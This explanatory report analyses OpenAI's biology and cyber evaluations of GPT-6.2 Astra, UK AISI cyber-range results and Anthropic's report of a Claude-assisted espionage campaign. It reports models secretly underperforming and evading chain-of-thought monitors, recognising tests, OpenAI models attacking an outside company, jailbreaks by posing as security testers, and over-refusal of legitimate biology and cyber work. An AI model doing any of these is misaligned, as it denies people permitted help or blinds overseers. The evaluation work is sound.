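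OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a railfree version of the model would reveal sensitive ideas for biological threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is weaker evidence against a Critical rating than it may seem, because the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. The Critical definition concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would presumably ask much better questions.

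Another outside group, Sequitur Research, tested something closer to the automation part of the definition. It asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check the results, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements, unlike most of the other testers.

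OpenAI has not set a threshold for this test, so no result on it can yet require stronger safeguards. The company has good reason to be careful about choosing a number, because a simulation of a well-equipped laboratory leaves out many of the things that go wrong in a real one.

Turner also describes two exploratory tests of how useful the model would be to a researcher. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so a model can't score well by remembering the answers, but the sample is small. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents new computational methods for problems in biology and receives separate scores for their accuracy and novelty. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody thought to test for.

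OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology. In the system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company says it is developing four representative scenarios to guide its safeguards. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra should already be rated Critical but is not confident.

His main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. He thinks it is the best explanation for the flat scores. This is possible, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade its monitors. But chance and differences between question sets would also produce scores that rise a few points on one benchmark and fall a few on another, so the case for sandbagging is weak.

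If the model did sandbag, the test of raw ability would underestimate it even with the railfree version, because removing a model's refusals makes it answer but does not make it answer as well as it can.

### Limits of an eighteen-day test

SecureBio had eighteen days between first access and its final report, and it had the updated versions for only seven of them. That is enough time to run benchmarks and question a model by hand, but not to run a trial with human participants to measure uplift.

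OpenAI also decided when the test began and which versions SecureBio received. SecureBio kept control of its methods and follows its own published principles, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But even a fully independent tester can only report on the versions it receives. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven days after it sent the updated versions, so an auditor should confirm that nothing relevant changed in between.

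Small differences between models' scores should be interpreted with caution. Infobae reported that on 30 October OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results in the GPT-6 Astra system card, lowering the model's score on the specialised biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The model had been able to search the web during the test, unlike the models it was compared with. Web access raised the score by 2.4 points, nearly as much as the three-point gain on the virology test from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

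Readers can spot such problems only if developers explain how they ran each test, and in 2025 they often did not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a checklist for reporting biological and chemical tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any single test, and the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

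### The cost of refusing too much

SecureBio also uses BioTIER, a benchmark that mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. On a benchmark of only dangerous requests, a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score but be useless to biologists. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best models combine trained refusals with classifiers and refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

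Wrongly refusing even 1% of safe prompts can affect many people, because most people who ask about biology mean no harm. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless biology questions for every 10 dangerous ones. At GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rates, it would refuse about 1,000 harmless questions and stop about seven dangerous ones. This could still be worthwhile if one of the seven might have led to an epidemic, but it would hinder researchers who have done nothing wrong.

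The rate is probably much higher than 1% for researchers who work on dangerous pathogens, because their ordinary questions resemble the ones a safeguard should block. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on biological risks, which gives some idea of the problem, although those questions are not a sample of what scientists ask.

The loss grows as models become more useful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists. This is advertising, but there is some laboratory evidence of useful work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and select candidates. Designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target is a basic step in making many medicines,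 and a safeguard that blocked the whole subject would also block this work.

OpenAI responds by giving approved organisations a model that refuses less, GPT-Rosalind-6. To use it, an organisation has to show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and control over who can log in. This is sensible, but a small laboratory may find the paperwork harder than a drug company does. Approved organisations still get some refusals. The previous version refused 1.8% of the biological risk questions, and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused about five times as many.

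Approved access also moves some of the risk from the model to the approval process. If OpenAI wrongly approved an organisation, or an employee of an approved organisation shared a password, someone unsuitable could use a more permissive model than the public gets. A tester could test the approval process too, for instance by applying as an invented laboratory.

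## OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber capability

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the top level of its Preparedness Framework and one level above the model's biology rating. The cyber rating of OpenAI's models rose from High to Critical within about seven months in 2026. OpenAI still released the models, with stronger safeguards.

### From High to Critical

The definitions come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches High in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks.

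A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, at every level of severity and "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. A hardened target has extra layers of protection, so one flaw is rarely enough to break in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used this definition in August, and OpenAI used it again in September, so the threshold stayed the same while GPT-6 Astra was crossing it.

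| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra, still in development | Could not rule out Critical |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Treated as High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability, which OpenAI did as a precaution. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before GPT-6 Astra, stayed at High because it failed in tests to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, one day after reaching that conclusion.

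OpenAI's November rating covers Sol as well as the flagship, Astra. Sol has been the cheaper alternative since the launch of GPT-6, and its rating rose from High to Critical in eight weeks. Developers pay a quarter as much for GPT-6.2 Sol as for GPT-6.2 Astra, which matters because long attacks use a lot of computing.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI's early evidence came from capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The exercises are easy to mark because the model either produces the text or doesn't. But each puzzle is designed to have a solution, whereas someone studying real software may be looking for a flaw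 that isn't there. By September 2026 the scores were too high to tell models apart, and OpenAI retired the exercises.

It replaced them mainly with tests of exploit development, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the official fix. It earns partial credit for up to 16 steps, and full credit if it can run arbitrary code on the target in at least one of five attempts.

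GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks that knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, too late for GPT-6 Astra to have learned about them in training. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae's report on the November system card.

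The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the model, gives 39.0% for it on the June–August test and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the text of its September card, OpenAI gives no percentage and says only that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The set of flaws may have changed, because Infobae describes flaws in both V8 and Chrome. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may differ from those published at launch. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.7 times as often as GPT-6 Astra if the older model's rate was 31.5%, and 1.4 times as often if it was 39.0%.

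Small differences in score on this test, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Sol, could easily be due to chance. All five percentages are multiples of half a point, which would fit ten attempts at each of 20 flaws. With that many attempts, the margin of error on the 53.5% score would be about ±7 points if every attempt were independent, and about ±22 if a model always succeeded or always failed on a given flaw.

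Other tests point the same way as the browser results, though their percentages are not comparable with one another.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working attacks, with no partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
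| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, though both test whether a model can exploit known flaws. ExploitGym covers a wider range of software and counts an attack only if it uses the intended flaw, so an attack using a different flaw the model remembered would have failed there.

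Tests with known flaws also don't measure whether a model can find new ones, which is half of the zero-day condition in the Critical definition. The June–August test produced some unplanned evidence of this ability when GPT-6 Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

OpenAI tested this ability directly by giving GPT-6 Astra hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and telling it to find and exploit new flaws. The model could use up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. The model broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They told the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model also went from an ordinary user's permissions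 to full control of the operating system in under 12 hours.

This is much better evidence for the Critical rating than any benchmark score, but it covers only two targets, and the definition requires "many". OpenAI has sensibly withheld the product names because the flaws may not have been fixed everywhere. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well protected the targets were, though an auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could.

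The last two tests in the table are from Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular concluded that attackers using the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". One of the flaws the model found let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. But the model solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

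Infobae reports that the GPT-6.2 models did not solve any of the 15 hardest challenges in November either. Irregular's hardest group had only seven challenges in September, so the two results may not cover the same tasks. Neither result shows that such targets are safe. If the challenges were a random sample of hard targets, failing all seven would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%, and failing all 15 with a rate of up to about 18% (both at 95% confidence).

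Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, since the Critical definition is about hardened targets. The two companies may draw the line between "hardened" and "fully hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time and help from other agents. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, though it could have cited Irregular's result to stay at High and avoid the burdens of a Critical rating.

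### What the rating changed

OpenAI tightened its internal security before it confirmed the rating. In August it paused any work with GPT-6 Astra that did not meet new rules, whose requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also began to monitor everything the model did with tools, including its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. The monitors alert staff who can stop the work. The model had to pass tests of whether it stayed within its instructions before OpenAI's engineers could use it widely for programming.

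Some pauses that summer had causes other than the rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company halted some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach, in which other OpenAI models had attacked an outside company. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August for related reasons. For an auditor who wants to know whether the threshold itself can stop work, the relevant pause is the one in August that followed from the finding that OpenAI could not rule out Critical.

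Customers mostly noticed the model's refusals. By default, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI also trained it to resist jailbreaks, and it refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated half of those prompts with an attacking program that it had not used in training, so memorized attacks don't fully explain the improvement.

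Four outside companies looked for ways to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed. Its testers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal rules behind the safeguards, and one part of their search used about 200,000 hours of AI chip time. The outside companies may have found no qualifying jailbreaks partly because they had less access.

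OpenAI's Daybreak programme reserves fuller cyber abilities for people the company has vetted. With Daybreak Blue access, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for proofs of concept and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks that test a system's defences. It still fully completed only 3.5% of more advanced cyber requests. In early November OpenAI added a specialised model for defenders, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

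Two weeks later, OpenAI made the default refusals stricter for the GPT-6.2 models. It cited their greater cyber ability as a reason, though their weaker resistance to jailbreaks also contributed. At launch, it planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller group that it approves separately for Daybreak Red. Vetted defenders gained a new specialised model in November, but most had to wait for fuller access to the most capable model.

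### The cost to defenders

Restrictions on cyber help are hard to design because attackers and defenders often need the same thing. Suppose a volunteer maintains a free software library, and an automated scan reports 40 possible flaws, of which only four are exploitable. With a model that can write proofs of concept, she might know by evening which four to repair first, while checking the list by hand may take her weeks. A criminal with the same list would also want a proof of concept, but he needs only one that works.

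A classifier given only the request cannot distinguish these two people, so OpenAI relies on vetting. But the volunteer may be slower to apply than a bank's security team, and may not know the programme exists. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must also switch on stronger account security, which is reasonable because a thief who stole the account would have the same access.

OpenAI admits that its restrictions hinder legitimate work. In September it expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to "create more friction than we ultimately intend". In November, according to Infobae, it acknowledged that the new limits restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks. Most defenders therefore got less help from the newer models, even though these were better at cyber work.

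The value of giving defenders early access to a model depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws it finds. If everyone learned of a new flaw from a model on the same day, criminals could exploit it at once, while a hospital might take weeks to install the fix. Early access gives defenders a head start, but that advantage shrinks when attackers can get similar help from another company's model. A long delay before general release then leaves unvetted defenders worst off.

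### Weak tests and test recognition

In cyber evaluations, a success is much more informative than a failure. A working attack on unfamiliar software proves that the model can carry one out, whereas a failed attempt may only reflect weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the model.

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that further training, longer runs or different tools could reveal more capability. In the browser test, for example, the model first succeeded after 29 hours, so it would have failed a test with a one-day limit. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also described its results as minimum capabilities, after GPT-6.2 Astra broke through its hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts.

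Refusals can lower a score too. OpenAI ran some of GPT-6 Astra's published exploit tests with Daybreak Blue access. With that access, the model still left 8% of proof-of-concept requests incomplete, and some of those may have been refusals rather than failures.

Weak elicitation casts most doubt on the lower ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating rests on its failure to complete attacks, so the rating is reliable only if the testers tried hard enough to make those attacks work. This is less of a concern for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, which rests mainly on attacks that succeeded.

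A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which would hide a dangerous ability, or it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make it look safer to release.

To test how well GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance, OpenAI instructed it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On programming tasks, the monitor caught none of GPT-6 Astra's deliberately wrong answers.

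These tests show that the model can hide underperformance when instructed to, but not that it would choose to on its own. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor without asking the model to evade it, the model did not hide what it was doing. Still, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

The British institute's tests suggest one reason. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads a model's working has less to read if the model can do more without it. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing from what the institute received. The institute did not test whether the model evades monitors and did not claim that it does.

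Counting how often a model recognises a test is difficult for the same reason. In a September revision of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI stressed that its count covers only what the model writes about how someone will grade or monitor it. The count misses cases where the model recognises a test but writes nothing about it.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, according to passages of the November card quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Mowshowitz, the newsletter's author, suspects that the model also held back in some of the British institute's work. He reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. A simpler explanation for this than holding back is that the challenges left in Irregular's set are very hard. The model did much better on OpenAI's browser test, so it would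 have had to hold back for Irregular but not for OpenAI.

Test recognition does little to undermine the Critical rating, because a model that holds back when it recognises a test can only score too low, and these models are already rated at the top level. It is a bigger problem for the evidence that they are safe to release. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a simulated test with impossible or very difficult tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That could mean GPT-6 Astra is much better behaved, or that it recognised the trap. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider the findings on test recognition alongside this result.

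Testers could disguise a test as ordinary work, or compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use. To detect hidden ability, they could briefly train the model on a few solved examples and see whether its score rises by more than such limited training should produce. An auditor can check whether OpenAI tried such methods before treating a low score as reassuring.

### Whether Critical is a limit

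In December 2025, GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance* described Critical as a threshold "that would prohibit public release". Nine months later, OpenAI released a model rated Critical. Critics can reasonably question the purpose of the top level if a company may sell a model that reaches it.

The original version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, allowed release only if a model's risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and required development to stop if the risk remained critical. The 2025 version has no fixed cut-off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI delays a model with unacceptable risk or adds safeguards until the risk is lower. Critical now describes what a model can do without safeguards, and the release decision depends on the risk that remains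 once safeguards are in place.

There is a good argument against banning the model because of what it can do without safeguards. In practice, the safeguards block nearly all work like the browser break-in for customers with default access. A ban would also deny the model to programmers, scientists and the defenders who could use it to repair software.

OpenAI answers the objection by saying that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. Their evidence included a safeguards report that OpenAI published only in summary because some details could help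 attackers.

OpenAI set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and its own employees judged whether the safeguards met that standard, although the company had a commercial interest in selling the model. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that the safeguards make misuse much harder. The model on its own still complied with 8.5% of the hostile cyber prompts, though classifiers and account checks would stop some of those attempts. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitor for unauthorised actions runs in parallel with the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. If someone stole the weights, most of the safeguards would no longer apply.

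The limit had some effect in August, when OpenAI stopped non-compliant work and delayed the release. But it took OpenAI only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical to announcing that the safeguards were good enough. So far the rating has delayed a model by weeks and restricted what most customers can do with it, which is useful but much less than a prohibition.

The Critical rating may have less force from here, because the framework has no level above it. OpenAI decided in advance that a model crossing from High to Critical would need stronger protection during development. It has set no such threshold between GPT-6.2 Sol and a future model that can defeat the targets that withstood Irregular's tests. Mowshowitz suggests adding a higher level for cyber. Without one, OpenAI would have to notice that the old safeguards were no longer enough, probably with a launch date already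 set.

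## The UK's simulated attacks and a real espionage campaign

OpenAI based its Critical rating for cyber capability mainly on its own tests. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results from a test it had designed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run that finished. Engadget reported that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this.

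### How a cyber range measures ability

A capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests one skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring on a real network.

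Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack, as they do in a long laboratory experiment. With one try at each of 32 steps, a model would finish the whole attack about 27% of the time if it had a 96% chance of completing each step, and about 52% of the time if it had a 98% chance. Models in a range can often retry a step, so actual results follow this calculation less closely. It still helps explain why results on a range can jump when a model has improved only slightly on separate tasks.

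A model's success rate on a range depends on how the testers set up the exercise. They may start the model outside the company's defences or inside them, as if someone had already broken into one machine. Starting inside is easier, and a model that succeeds from there has not shown that it could break in. The testers also choose the goal, and stealing one file is much narrower than shutting a company down. They repeat the attack several times because the same model may take a different route each time.

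The computing budget limits how long the model can keep trying. Testers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the institute's hardest range used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. With a limit of 70 million, at least half of its successful runs would have failed.

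Finally, testers have to decide what counts as success. They can count only complete attacks, or they can give credit for each step.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The institute built The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended corporate network with a chain of weaknesses for models to find. The goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones for scoring. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

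In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. If the institute had counted only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that completed no steps.

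A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

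Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so the institute knew of no way through when it began testing.

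| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 machines, weakly defended | Three separate parts, hardened |
| Planted route | Yes, with 32 steps | No |
| Starting position | Inside the network | Meant to be outside the protected systems, with no login credentials |
| Goal | Take data from a protected database | Gain administrative control of the research systems |
| Complete attacks | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 in a later version | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

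GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even $429 is less than many companies pay for a day of a human specialist's time, so computing costs would do little to deter an attacker with an unguarded copy of either model.

### What ten or twelve runs can show

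Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, one would still beat the other by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second.

The institute would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. This would be affordable for many models. A full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so all 84 runs would cost about $7,100.

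Rankings of different models have the same problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview finished it three times. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the institute's expert-level tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%. Neither gap is a good reason to call one model more dangerous than the other.

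Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much more informative, though they don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 90% would have about a 28% chance of producing the same record. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the success rate *p* at which twelve straight successes would happen only 5% of the time. Solving *p*^12 = 0.05 gives a lower bound of about 78%.

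For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 76%. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the model's twelfth run short. If the institute had counted that run as a failure, the lower bound would have dropped to about 66%. Excluding it was reasonable, but testers who can discard runs after seeing how they are going could improve or worsen a model's record, so an auditor should ask when they set the exclusion rule.

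Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the two models would have had three failures in 15 runs. If those failures were distributed at random, the probability that all three would be GPT-5.6 Sol's is one in 455.

However, all of these runs used the same network. Repeating the attack shows that GPT-6.2 Astra did not simply get lucky, but it does not show how many other hardened networks would withstand it. To estimate a success rate across networks, the institute would need many different ones, and at five months each, a single team would take more than four years to build ten. The institute said that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, Constantin reports, but they add only one network to the two hardened targets in OpenAI's own test.

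### Conditions that made Zero Energy easier

The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, as is usual in capability tests. It also disconnected the range from the internet, which probably made the task harder.

The most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy had software that automatically blocks some suspicious activity on individual machines, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or shut the attacker out, so the models could act conspicuously without anyone responding. Irregular's September tests give some reason to think this matters, because GPT-6 Astra had apparently improved more at breaking in than at avoiding detection. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

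A security team would have to be on duty overnight and at weekends, though. An attack that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took the median 15.4 hours would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday.

The institute also turned off some Windows security features, including one that protects stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Both choices may have left open routes of attack that an up-to-date network would have closed.

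A mistake in the network's settings also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login credentials. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside, but it is still useful for comparison with The Last Ones, which also starts inside the network. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, and if so, the mistake can't have made the range easy. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

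It is less clear whether a real network would be harder or easier to attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now use, so the models did not face cloud defences. But it also has no staff to deceive and no forgotten old systems to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

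### Why the institute calls the results a floor

Despite these caveats, the institute said its findings should be read "as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). One reason is that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

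It also saw new behavior from the models, which formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A model that only repeats known attacks should fail when none of them works, but it is harder to predict from documented attacks when a model that can do original research will fail.

GPT-6.2 Astra has already solved the range in all 12 attempts, so the range can no longer measure improvement in success rate. A much better model would get the same score and could be told apart only by its speed and cost. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Zero Energy was meant to be harder, but it lost most of its ability to distinguish between those models the first time AISI used it.

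"Floor" fairly describes what the models can do on this range, since the institute cautions that weak elicitation may have understated their ability. But the word could mislead anyone who applies it to real attacks. The models might do worse against a real company, because the range gives them an easier starting position and has no defenders.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. That inference is reasonable, since it requires only that some companies are less secure than Zero Energy.

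He advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His other advice was familiar, such as disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet, but he wanted companies to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

A simulation cannot show whether attackers use these abilities. Anthropic offered early, much-disputed evidence in November 2025, when it reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but China rejected the accusation.

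According to Anthropic, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. It got past Claude's refusals partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and told the affected organisations.

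Anthropic claimed that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. How much independence this shows depends on what Anthropic counted. Suppose an operation takes 1,000 actions, and a person takes three of them: choosing the target, approving the break-in and deciding which data to steal. The model has done 99.7% of the actions, but the person has made most of the important decisions. To check Anthropic's figure, an outsider would need the logs and a rule for what counts as an action.

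Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing that would let them check its account. Companies that report an attack usually share indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations can search for in their own records. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic's report for including none. The report also did not name the victims. Other critics thought that the attackers had mostly automated familiar tools, and noted that Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful. Anthropic also had to correct its initial claim that the model made thousands of requests per second.

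These are good reasons to doubt the precise figures, but they cast less doubt on whether the campaign happened. Anthropic could see the conversations on its own service, and its report embarrassed the company by showing that spies had used its product for weeks. Anthropic also made Claude look less capable by reporting that it sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, so the operators had to check its work.

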